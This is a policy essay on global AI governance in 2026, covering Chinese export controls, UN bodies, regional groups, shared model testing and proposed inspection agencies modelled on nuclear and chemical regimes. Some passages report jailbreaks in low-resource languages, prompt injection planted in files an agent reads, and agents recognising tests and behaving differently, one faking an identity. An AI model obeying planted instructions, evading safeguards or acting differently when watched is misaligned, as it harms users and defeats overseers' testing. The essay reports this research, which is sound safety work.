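The proposal that China's commerce ministry issued on 16 October 2026 lists 23 AI technologies, some of them used in models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that a company would need permission to install a restricted model abroad, but not to serve foreign customers through a website, an app or a programming interface. The draft exempts technology that developers have already published openly. The ministry said that most AI technology could still be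 exported freely and that it wanted to prevent misuse. Until the ministry issues a final list, exporters must register in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

For now, this would change little for a Brazilian or Kenyan company that has already downloaded a Chinese model. It could matter more if Chinese developers stop publishing later models. China acted without consulting the countries that use its technology, much as the United States did in June and November.

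The American rule of November did the opposite on one point, deleting a control on the export of model weights that the Biden administration had written and its successor had never enforced. The Commerce Department can still restrict a particular model by letter, as it did with Anthropic's model. If China adopts its draft, an Emirati data centre could need an American licence for its chips and a Chinese one for a model that runs on them.

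## Emerging economies, the United Nations and regional groups

Few developing countries can restrict what other countries buy, and most hear about new American or Chinese export rules only after the decision. Their influence comes from their numbers. The Group of 77, a negotiating bloc founded in 1964, has 134 members, enough to win almost any vote in the UN General Assembly if they vote together. In 2025 its members helped create two UN bodies on AI. Many of them also belong to regional groups with their own AI plans, and some have joined a new organisation led by China.

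### Computing, languages and a share of the gains

Speaking for the Group of 77 and China in Geneva in July 2026, Uruguay's delegation said AI is "first and foremost, a development issue" (Group of 77, 2026). The bloc wants help with computing capacity, data, energy and skilled people, and new sources of funding for them. It also wants technology transfer, and training that strengthens universities and regulators rather than one-off courses. Its members insist on "policy space", meaning the freedom to choose their own rules.

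Computing is the most obvious gap. *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026) cites figures from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's telecoms agency. More than 150 countries have no AI computing hub, while India has at least five and Japan at least four. American and Chinese companies operate over 90% of the data centres that other organisations use for AI work. A Kenyan university can rent processors from one of these companies, but it pays in dollars and has no say over the terms. India's government has tried to fill the gap at home by renting out about 38,000 processors to researchers and start-ups for less than a dollar an hour.

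People speak more than 7,000 languages, but developers train AI models on only a small fraction of them, and machine translation errors can affect diagnoses and treatment, according to The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*. Models can also cost more to use in languages with little text online, because developers charge by the token and a model may split an Amharic sentence into several times as many tokens as the same sentence in English.

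Developing countries also want a share of the gains from their own data. The South Centre, a research body that developing countries set up, wants global rules to include benefit-sharing. Its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) warned that these countries could become dependent on foreign systems, including some trained on their own national data. A health ministry might, for example, give a foreign company its patients' scans and later have to buy the diagnostic tool built from them.

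Richer governments have put more weight on the dangers of very capable models. Signatories of the 2023 Bletchley declaration warned of catastrophic harm, and signatories of the November 2026 Paris declaration singled out cyberattacks and loss of control. The Group of 77 gives safety one paragraph in its statement and adds that countries need practical support to apply safety principles. The division is not simply between rich and poor, however. The UN received more than 1,500 written submissions before the Geneva meeting. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, and most other groups put safety first, according to IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026). Kenya and South Africa, both members of the Group of 77, signed the Call for Control in September.

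Testing serves both sets of priorities. A government that cannot examine a model has to trust the developer, whatever it thinks about catastrophic risk. Safeguards can also fail in languages that developers neglect. In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) translated harmful requests into Zulu, Scots Gaelic and other languages with little training text. An attacker who could try several of these languages got past GPT-4's safeguards on 79% of the requests. Developers have released much stronger models since then, but only tests in Zulu can show how well their safeguards work in that language. Paying for such tests would serve African users and close a route that attackers anywhere could use.

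### How the UN's scientific panel works

UN members agreed in the Global Digital Compact of 2024 to create a scientific panel on AI and a yearly dialogue on governing it. They settled the details in August 2025, when the General Assembly adopted the resolution *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) by consensus. Neither the panel nor the dialogue covers military AI.

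The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. The UN secretary-general invites applications and recommends a list, and the General Assembly appoints the members. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, and UN staff cannot serve. Candidates must disclose conflicts of interest.

More than 2,600 people applied for the first panel. The ITU, UNESCO and the UN's digital office reviewed the applications, AP (2026) reported. The 40 members appointed on 12 February 2026 come from 37 countries, and eight are from Africa. The United States, China and Germany have two members each. The resolution requires one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country. They are the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa.

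The Panel's members review existing research and publish one report a year, along with shorter briefs when they see a need. They may not prescribe policy, and they have no power to test a model, demand data from a company or investigate an accident. The UN supports them from existing resources, and anything more depends on voluntary contributions.

The United Nations' scientific panel on AI published its first report on 1 July 2026, four months after its first meeting. The *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) puts the American share of computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers at 75% and the Chinese share at 15%. It describes an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers need evidence to act but may be too late by the time they have it. It also finds that most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess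 frontier models. Little of this was new to specialists, but a negotiator from Senegal or Chile could now cite it from a UN body with members from every region. The Group of 77 did so within a week.

### The comparison with the climate panel

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), founded in 1988, is the obvious model for the AI panel. Both review existing research instead of doing their own and are meant to inform policy without dictating it. They differ most in what governments do before a report is published.

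| Step | IPCC | UN panel on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the questions | Governments agree an outline | Members decide within a broad mandate |
| Choosing the authors | Governments and observer organisations nominate them; an elected bureau selects | The secretary-general recommends members; the General Assembly appoints them |
| Reviewing drafts | Experts and governments comment | No formal role for governments |
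| Approving the summary | Governments approve it line by line | Panel members reach broad agreement among themselves |
| Time per full report | Six to seven years | One year |

The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* explains how this difference came about. Its author, Tony Oweke, negotiated for the developing countries. These countries wanted governments to have some link to the Panel, so that governments could guide its administration and play a larger part in nominating experts. Richer states firmly opposed any channel that might let governments influence the Panel's findings, and largely won.

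The Panel is faster than the IPCC as a result. An IPCC-length cycle that began when ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 would finish in late 2028 at the earliest. Governments also could not weaken the Panel's sentence on American and Chinese computing power, whereas in the IPCC, oil-producing states have used line-by-line approval to argue over wording for days.

But governments find it harder to dismiss science after approving a summary of it, and no government has approved anything the AI panel writes. Oweke warns that scientists who are completely isolated from governments can become irrelevant to them. The IPCC's record suggests that approval offers only limited protection against dismissal. In December 2018 the United States, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait refused to "welcome" an IPCC report at the UN climate conference, two months after governments had approved its summary. In January 2026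 President Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from the IPCC.

The AI Panel has a harder time getting evidence than climate scientists, who can measure temperatures and ice themselves. Much of what matters about a frontier model is known only to its developer. Four of the 40 members have their main jobs at large American technology companies, Oweke notes, although governments wanted the Panel to be independent of industry. Excluding such people would have deprived the Panel of some of the few experts who have seen frontier development firsthand. The founding resolution also leaves out rules for drafting reports and settling disagreements. When the Assembly appointed the Panel, Britain's delegate urged the members to agree on such rules and publish them, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*.

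### The Geneva dialogue of July 2026

The Panel presents its report at the second new body, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The Dialogue meets for up to two days each year, alternating between Geneva and New York, and is open to governments, companies, researchers and campaign groups. Two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, write a summary under their own names. Participants do not negotiate a text.

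Estonia and El Salvador chaired the first Dialogue in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. According to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*, more than 3,000 participants attended, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) reports 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states. By either count, far more governments took part than at any of the AI summits.

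The main product was the co-chairs' summary. UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the four points on which they saw views converging:

- AI has great promise for development, if countries build capacity as well as gaining access.
- Gaps in computing, data and skills decide which countries benefit, so closing them needs sustained investment.
- Developers and governments must respect human rights throughout an AI system's life, and protect children in particular.
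- No government or company can govern AI alone.

The agreement on human rights was weaker than the summary implies. The EJIL: Talk! analysis, written by three legal scholars, compared the delegations' statements. The EU, Australia and Uruguay referred to human rights law, while Japan, Türkiye and the Group of 77, for which Uruguay gave a separate statement, did not mention human rights. The scholars also found little agreement on where governments should deal with threats to peace and security. Delegations repeatedly raised access to the technology, and the scholars think the Dialogue could produce commitments on it.

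The meeting also produced a proposal for a "Dialogue of Dialogues", in which the UN would link existing initiatives so that their rules fit together, rather than create a regulator. Costa Rica suggested reaching "minimum viable interoperability" by 2027, which would mean shared terms, comparable risk categories, compatible incident reports and tests in several languages. A developer in Nairobi could then prepare one set of documents for several markets. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) supports the idea but accepts that it cannot put binding limits on the United States or China.

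The second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, has a harder task. Its co-chairs must consult governments and try to agree "common understandings" on priorities for governing AI. These will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact in the Assembly session that opens in September 2027, when governments may also decide whether the Panel and the Dialogue continue.

### The New Delhi summit

India had already brought a similar agenda to the series of summits that began at Bletchley. In February 2026 it became the first developing country to host one, the fourth in the series, called the AI Impact Summit and held in New Delhi.

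Eighty-six countries and two international organisations endorsed the declaration when India released it on 21 February. They included China, as well as the United States and Britain, which had both refused to sign in Paris a year earlier. The signatories agreed that AI should be secure and trustworthy and that everyone should share its benefits, but they accepted no binding duties. They took note of several voluntary projects, including a charter on spreading access to AI, a collection of successful uses for countries to copy, a store of tools and benchmarks for testing, and a network of scientific institutions.

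At the summit, companies separately made voluntary promises to publish anonymised statistics on how people use their models, so that governments could see the effects on jobs, and to strengthen testing in more languages and local settings. Developing countries had asked for both, and outsiders can check these promises more easily than a promise to be trustworthy. However, as with the Seoul commitments, nobody is responsible for checking them.

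With India as host, the summit gave more attention to jobs, farming, health and languages, and less to whether companies had kept their earlier safety promises. India also attracted a broader group of signatories than Britain or France had, probably partly because the declaration's demands were modest. On 20 February, the day before the declaration came out, the White House official Michael Kratsios told the summit that the United States "totally" rejected global governance of AI. His government could hold that view and still endorse the declaration. By contrast, the military AI summits lost signatories that same month, when governments wrote more specific recommendations.

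India also pursued its own interests that week by joining Pax Silica and announcing large investments in data centres. Funding for poorer countries remained unresolved. In New Delhi, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked for a global fund of $3 billion to build AI skills, data and affordable computing in developing countries. A year earlier, investors had pledged many times that amount for France alone.

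### BRICS, ASEAN, the African Union and WAICO

Several emerging economies also work through groups smaller than the UN, but none of these groups has yet imposed a binding duty on a frontier developer.

| Group | Members | Main AI instrument | Money | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRICS | 11 on Brazil's 2025 list, including Saudi Arabia | Leaders' statement of July 2025 | No dedicated fund in the statement | Voluntary |
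| ASEAN | 11 | Guide of 2024, extended to generative AI in 2025 | Mostly members' own budgets | Voluntary; some members legislate separately |
| African Union | 55 | Continental strategy of 2024 | $60 billion fund proposed at a 2025 summit in Kigali | First phase ends in 2026 |
| WAICO | 29 founders | Founding agreement of July 2026 | 5,000 training places promised by China | Agreement signed; headquarters in Shanghai |

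In Rio de Janeiro in July 2025, BRICS leaders issued a statement on AI governance that called for the UN to be at the centre of global rules, wider access to technology, support for open-source models and respect for each state's sovereignty. These positions are close to those of the Group of 77, but they are more significant coming from BRICS because one of its members, China, hosts frontier developers. The members' interests differ on practical questions, however. India and the United Arab Emirates belong to the American-led Pax Silica, while Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and Ethiopia helped found China's new organisation. BRICS also has no permanent secretariat that could turn a leaders' statement into a programme.

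The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) has produced the most practical guidance. In its 2024 guide, which draws heavily on a Singaporean framework, ASEAN asks companies to estimate how likely an AI system is to cause harm and how serious the harm would be, then decide how closely a person must supervise it. A film recommendation may need no supervision, while a doctor should make the final decision on a diagnosis. Reuters reported in 2023 that officials had sent a draft to companies including Meta, IBM and Google for comment. The final guide suits business and contains no penalties. Vietnam has gone further on its own with an AI law that took effect in March 2026.

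In an opinion article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, a researcher at a Chinese institute welcomed such regional work as a "third path", borrowing the phrase from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank. The researcher also warned that very strict regional rules could create market barriers, and asked for openness to foreign companies that comply. China has a commercial interest here because its developers want Southeast Asian customers. ASEAN's voluntary approach has given Chinese and American companies little to object to.

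The African Union's strategy covers the most countries and has the widest gap between ambition and resources. In the first phase, from 2025 to 2026, member states are supposed to write national strategies, set up institutions and find money. At a summit in Kigali in April 2025, African governments proposed a $60 billion fund drawing on public, private and charitable money. That figure was a target, and the summit's declaration did not say how much each contributor would pay. Some projects are going ahead without the fund. Chatham House describes an "AI factory" initiative that develops models in African languages and prices its services in local currencies, which protects customers from exchange-rate swings.

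China's initiative, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), is the newest. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, ten days after the Geneva Dialogue opened. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) lists Russia, Kazakhstan, Pakistan, Indonesia, Brazil, Venezuela, Ethiopia and Cameroon among the founders. According to Arab48, ten of the founders are African states and twelve are Asian. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reported in *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) that the founders want AI to be "beneficial, safe and fair", but it did not mention a budget, a voting rule or any power over developers.

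President Xi Jinping offered developing countries 5,000 places in training courses and seminars over five years. If China divided the places equally among the 134 members of the Group of 77, each would get about seven a year. InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026) reports that Xi also named ASEAN, the Arab League and the African Union as partners, and called for AI to stay under human control.

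WAICO's relation to the UN is ambiguous. China says the UN should be at the centre of AI governance, yet it has founded an organisation outside the UN system, headquartered in China. Guterres attended the signing, and in Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) he calls WAICO a "natural development" of an initiative that Xi launched in 2023. Joining requires little of a country like Ethiopia and may bring training or cheaper technology, and the country can still take part in the UN bodies. If WAICO starts to set technical standards, members that follow them could become more dependent on Chinese suppliers.

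### How far these states are under-represented

The most quoted evidence comes from a 2024 report by a UN advisory body, which examined seven international AI initiatives outside the UN, including the OECD and G20 principles, the Bletchley declaration and the drafting of the Council of Europe's convention. Only the G7 countries had taken part in all seven. Of the UN's 193 members, 118 had taken part in none, and Mills (2026) notes in *UN AI Vote Splits 79-57 as China Backs UN Rules* that most of those are in the Global South.

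That count is now partly out of date because it came before the New Delhi summit and the Geneva Dialogue, and many of the 118 countries have since taken part in one or both. It also left out regional bodies, so the African Union's strategy would not have changed it. The count measured participation rather than influence, since a country can attend every meeting without helping to write the draft.

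Participation also costs money. Camelli and de Mooij point out that the UN gave the Dialogue no new regular funding, so poorer delegations depend on donors for travel. Large companies do not have this problem. After the Dialogue, the ITU launched a commission on AI with 40 or more members, including heads of state and executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and the Chinese firm ZTE. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* that civil-society groups and academics protested because they had no seats. At the same event, Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, was asked how the Global South could get more than "a performative seat at the table". She replied that agreement among 193 states was "almost impossible".

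African governments are most clearly under-represented in making the rules that matter most to developers. The EU wrote its AI Act for its own market, California wrote its law on safety frameworks, and the US government alone decided who could use Anthropic's models. African governments had no vote on any of these, and more seats at the UN would not give them one.

### The American objection

The United States let the resolution founding the Panel pass by consensus in August 2025, but six months later it demanded a recorded vote on the Panel's members. The Assembly appointed them by 117 votes to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States in voting against. America's European and Asian allies voted in favour, as did Russia and China. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, Ukraine because the Panel included a Russian member.

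The American delegate, Lauren Lovelace, called the Panel "a significant overreach" of the UN's mandate and competence. She said that the United States would not hand authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian governments might influence, and that the selection of members had not been transparent. She wanted the UN to concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid, and said the United States would work with "like-minded nations" instead.

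This is hard to defend as a description of the Panel, because its members cannot regulate anything and two of them are American. The complaint about selection has more substance, because the Assembly voted on a single list that the secretary-general had drawn up. The objection is also about what the Panel could lead to. A scientific panel can help bring about a treaty, as the IPCC did with its first report in 1990, two years before governments adopted the UN climate convention. A government that wants no treaty on AI therefore has a reason to oppose the Panel.

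The United States and China repeated the argument in the Security Council in September 2026. The American representative opposed shifting responsibility for AI to international organisations, while China's called for limits and close cooperation, according to the Russian technology site CNews. Chinese Ambassador Fu Cong accused "some major powers" of trying to preserve their technological lead through monopoly. China has given up little by supporting the UN so far, since nothing the UN has adopted restricts Chinese developers.

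### A narrow majority in November

In late November 2026, a majority in the Assembly's economic committee proceeded without consensus in a vote on a 13-point resolution to support the Panel and the Dialogue. Russia proposed the resolution, and Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored it. Its supporters wanted to affirm the UN's central role in discussing civilian AI, widen access for developing countries and prevent a few companies and states from monopolising the technology.

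The UN committee approved the draft on AI governance by 79 votes to 57. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) gives 47 abstentions, while Russian reports give 42. Brazil, India and China voted in favour, according to 72news, a Russian site. The United States, the EU, Britain, Japan, Switzerland and Norway were among those against. Ireland, speaking for the EU, said the sponsors were trying to influence the review of the Global Digital Compact before governments had discussed it properly. Canada, Australia and New Zealand objected mainly to the procedure.

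The developing countries were divided. At least 55 of the Group of 77's 134 members did not vote for the resolution. Mexico voted yes but asked governments to respect the mandates they had already given the two bodies. Zambia abstained because nobody had secured the money for poorer countries to take a meaningful part in the next Dialogue, a problem the resolution's sponsors said they wanted to solve.

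The full Assembly was due to vote in December. Its resolutions on such matters are recommendations, so the United States can ignore them whatever the result. The vote also had a drawback, because the Russian text put the EU and Britain, which had supported the Panel in February, on the same side as Washington. Consensus had worked better in 2024, when the Assembly adopted an American resolution on safe AI in March and a Chinese one on capacity-building in July, both without a vote. Those texts also imposed no duties, but they led to the Panel and the Dialogue.

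The Assembly's decisions on the UN's own budget do bind its members. Developing countries could use this power to give the Panel regular funding and pay for poorer delegations to attend the Dialogue. They would need two-thirds of the votes cast under the UN Charter. The majority that appointed the Panel in February easily exceeded that threshold, but the 79 votes in November fell short at 58%. The United States would still owe the largest share of the cost, 22%, and it was already far behind on its UN payments in early 2026.

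## Shared testing and proposals for an inspection agency

The UN's scientific panel cannot test AI models or demand them from companies, but a smaller group of governments already tests models together. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES) has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Most take part through a national AI security institute. China, India and Brazil are not members. Several members also want an international institution to check what developers do, much as nuclear inspectors check reactors.

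### The testing network

At the Bletchley summit in 2023, governments and companies agreed that states should help test frontier models before and after release. Governments also hoped to share their results and develop common standards, according to the UK government's *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing*. The institutes formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes a year later. They dropped "safety" from the name after a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, when Britain also became coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

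The network works on measurement methods and does not approve or reject models. Members also have their own interests in it. The American member is part of the standards agency NIST, and NIST (2026) said it would "advocate for U.S. interests" in the discussions.

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how the members run a joint test. They took 699 English prompts on five kinds of harm, including violent crime, privacy violations and jailbreaks, and translated all or some of them into nine other languages. Singapore's institute ran the prompts on two models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, and had a third model grade the answers. Speakers of each language then graded the answers, and their grades overrode the model's where the two differed.

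Safeguards were slightly weaker in most other languages than in English, even in Japanese and Mandarin, but results stayed within about 10 to 15% of those in English. The safeguards were weakest against jailbreaks. In Malay, Kiswahili and several other languages, the models sometimes warned the user and then gave part of the harmful instructions.

A later exercise tested agents, which carry out tasks with software tools. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists every member except the United States as a participant. Britain led the work on cybersecurity, and Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, which used 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks openly asked the agent to commit a crime. In others, the request was innocent, but a file or web page that the agent had to read contained a malicious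 instruction, such as to send the user's money to a stranger. The tools were simulated.

On the fraud and leakage tasks, the larger agent passed about 46% on average and the smaller about 23%. These figures overstate the danger, because an agent also failed if it refused a harmless task or could not use the tools. The testers ran each combination of model and language only once.

The exercise gave better evidence about the tests themselves. The AI graders disagreed with people on 15% to 41% of tasks, depending on the grader and the language, and were usually too lenient. Some agents noticed that they were in a simulation. One created a fake identity and applied for a social security number, while cautioning that such simulations should be used responsibly. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, an inspector can learn little from a good result about how it will behave in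 use.

The network completed its first agreed guidance in July 2026. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) advises outside testers on choosing questions, getting a model's best performance and checking automated grades against human ones. It leaves out attempts to break safeguards, most problems specific to testing agents, studies of whether a model helps people do dangerous things, and how to interpret results. An international inspectorate would need agreed methods for all of these. The members plan to work on agents next, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

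### Who lets the testers in

The network didn't need developers' permission for the language exercise because anyone could download the two models it tested. But an institute needs the developer's cooperation to test an unreleased frontier model. In 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic promised the American institute early access to their models, but the agreements were not legally binding, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024).

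Even Britain's AI Security Institute, the best-funded government body that regularly tests frontier models, lost access in 2026, when the Trump administration asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with it before release. The administration reversed the policy in October after lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. Rozen reported the change as a sign that the administration was softening towards international safety work (*US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says*).

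Narayan was cautious about how long the arrangement would last. He said in NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* that a country that relies on another's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". Membership of the network does not entitle Britain, Kenya or Singapore to access a model, and Kenya and Singapore could expect even less certainty than Britain because they have less to offer American developers.

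### An institution with powers to check

In September's Call for Control, governments asked UN members to explore an institution that would set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold.

Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, would personally prefer a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) within the UN. But he wants to keep other options open so that nobody rejects the idea merely because the UN is involved, according to a DCNews report on his interview with Politico. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, also compared the proposed body to the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). He hopes the G7 and the G20 will take it up.

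About 400 scientists, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, asked in October for a narrower body that would set rules for containing models with strong hacking abilities and keep a register of serious incidents. They wanted developers to keep such models disconnected from outside networks at first, according to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026). Finlay's *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* (2026) suggests linking the testing network to the UN's scientific panel. This would give the panel access to testing expertise and give countries outside the network some say in what the institutes measure.

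Much of the Call's proposal is still undecided, as a hypothetical case shows. A Californian developer is training Model X with 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, above the thresholds in European and Korean law. Two months before the planned release, its staff find that the model can break into a simulated company network without help.

| Step | What would happen to Model X | What governments have not decided |
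|---|---|---|
| Threshold | The model becomes a matter for other states | Whether computing power, a test score or an incident triggers this, and who sets the level |
| Notice | The developer reports the finding | Whether it must, how soon, and whether to its own government or to the institution |
| Testing | Independent experts examine the model | Who chooses them, and whether they can test a version without safeguards |
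| Verification | Inspectors confirm that the company is running the model it submitted, with the agreed protections | Which records, chips and buildings they may see, and who protects the secrets |
| Meeting | States discuss the results | Which states attend, how they vote and how much they learn |
| Response | States recommend or require action | Whether they can delay the release, and what follows if Washington refuses |

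The timing of the first two steps matters most. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* notes that the summer's break-ins by AI agents all happened during testing, before the models reached customers. A duty to report that began only at release would come too late for such cases. If it began during training, the developer would have to report on an unfinished product whose abilities it did not yet fully know.

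The last step depends on the United States, because the institution could publish a warning without American consent but could not make a Californian company wait. The UN General Assembly will hold an informal meeting on responsible AI on 15 December 2026, mainly to build support for the next Global Dialogue in May.

### Britain's plans for the G20

Britain did not sign the Call, but it wants to lead on the subject through the G20, which includes both powers. It takes over the G20 presidency from the United States in December 2026. In September, Prime Minister Andy Burnham promised to work towards "a single set of global principles and standards", according to NDTV's *UK To Put AI At Heart Of Its G20 Presidency In 2027* (2026).

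He gave more detail to a parliamentary committee on 30 November. Burnham wants G20 leaders to agree a "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails, which 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out:

- People can control AI systems, notice when they go wrong and step in.
- Developers tell governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
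- AI serves the public, for instance in science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The AI Security Institute is to publish proposed standards before the G20 meets in Miami in December. Leaders would then try to agree the compact in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*.

Burnham's urgency came partly from a letter in which the institute warned that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it, though the institute was highly uncertain about this. It found no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. Burnham accepted that the world could not wait until the Manchester summit to act, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

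The compact's form and legal force are not settled. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, which summarises a Politico analysis, predicts little progress in Miami and a year of private talks afterwards. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain needs both the United States and China on board. In October, the AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) stated that the institute was not trying to impose requirements on developers. Unless governments turn the institute's standards into law, the third guardrail will depend on companies agreeing to the checks.

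Companies have been willing to discuss principles. On 4 December, executives from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and others attended the launch of the Dumfries House Principles at Buckingham Palace. The principles state that developers and the businesses that use their models should share responsibility for foreseeable harm. But they are not meant to shape future regulation, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026).

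ABC Color's *Burnham anuncia una alianza de IA con EEUU para proteger "infraestructuras críticas"* (2026) reports that Burnham's model is the G20's response to the 2008 financial crisis, when small working groups agreed principles that each country then applied. The Oxford researcher Robert Trager, writing in *Foreign Affairs* on 3 December 2026, sees little hope of a binding treaty on the pace of AI for now. He proposes a dedicated standards body modelled on those that oversee global finance.

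Financial standards change national laws without a treaty. After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators on the Basel Committee agreed that banks should hold more capital, and governments wrote versions of the rule into law. The committee also publicly grades each member's version. In 2014 it found the EU's "materially non-compliant", but it had no power to punish the EU. An AI body built the same way could show which governments had weak rules. It would have more difficulty finding companies that broke them, because bank supervisors already had legal powers to examine banks, but most governments have no such powers over AI developers.

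### The record of inspection agencies

In 2024, Wasil and colleagues compared five security agreements to draw lessons for AI. They concluded that strong inspection powers had been vital to the nuclear and chemical agreements, and that the lack of such powers had undermined the ban on biological weapons.

| Agreement | Who checks | Main breach or dispute in the comparison | How it became known |
|---|---|---|---|
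| Nuclear safeguards | IAEA inspectors | Iran's secret nuclear sites | An Iranian opposition group exposed them |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Inspectors from its own organisation | Syria's use of chemical weapons | International investigations after attacks |
| START treaties on long-range nuclear arms | American and Russian inspectors, and satellites | Russia's halt to inspections | Russia acted openly |
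| Wassenaar Arrangement on exports | No inspectors | Russia's obstruction of new controls | Other members complained |
| Biological Weapons Convention | No inspectors | The Soviet weapons programme | Defectors revealed it |

Routine inspectors did not make the first discovery in any of these cases. They were more useful for confirming or disproving suspicions. Five cases are also too few to separate the effect of inspections from other causes, such as how badly states wanted the weapons.

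The IAEA, founded in 1957, has the longest record. Non-Proliferation Treaty members that have no nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material to the agency. Inspectors check these declarations against what they can weigh and sample, and leave seals and cameras to detect any removal between visits. If the agency's 35-member board finds a breach, it can report the state to the UN Security Council, which, unlike the agency, can order sanctions or military action.

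Iraq showed the weakness of checking only what a state declares. In the 1980s inspectors regularly visited its nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha and found nothing wrong. After the Gulf War of 1991 they discovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium, some of it in other buildings at the same site. The agency responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, which requires states that accept it to declare more and let inspectors visit undeclared places. When inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002, they correctly reported no evidence of a revived nuclear programme, but the United States and its allies invaded the following March.

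In North Korea, the inspectors themselves detected the breach in 1992, when their samples showed that the country had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. North Korea refused a special inspection, expelled the inspectors in 2002, left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Governments had 14 years' warning from the agency but failed to stop the programme.

Iran's case shows how much inspections depend on the politics around them. After years of sanctions, Iran agreed in 2015 to limit its nuclear programme and accept extensive monitoring. The IAEA was still confirming Iran's compliance when the United States left the deal in 2018 and brought back sanctions. Iran then began to exceed the limits. In June 2025 the agency's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States joined the attacks later that month. Iran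 suspended cooperation with the agency, and inspectors could no longer verify the location of about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, which is close to weapons grade.

The IAEA is an awkward model for AI because it mainly inspects states without nuclear weapons. The five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty choose which of their sites to open to inspectors. An AI agency would have to inspect the United States and China above all, and either could veto any sanctions in the Security Council.

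The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) is a better precedent for inspecting great powers. Its inspectors watched Russia and the United States destroy their chemical weapons. Members declared just over 72,000 tonnes, and the United States destroyed the last of it in July 2023, more than a decade late. The OPCW also inspects private chemical plants under rules that let companies protect trade secrets, and AI developers would want similar rules.

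Syria joined the chemical weapons treaty in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people and the United States threatened air strikes. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, all of which were destroyed by early 2016. But investigators concluded that Syrian forces had used sarin and chlorine in later attacks. In 2017 Russia vetoed an extension of the UN's part in the investigation. The OPCW's members then gave it the power to name those responsible. In 2021 they suspended Syria's voting rights, but neither step forced the government to give up what it had hidden.

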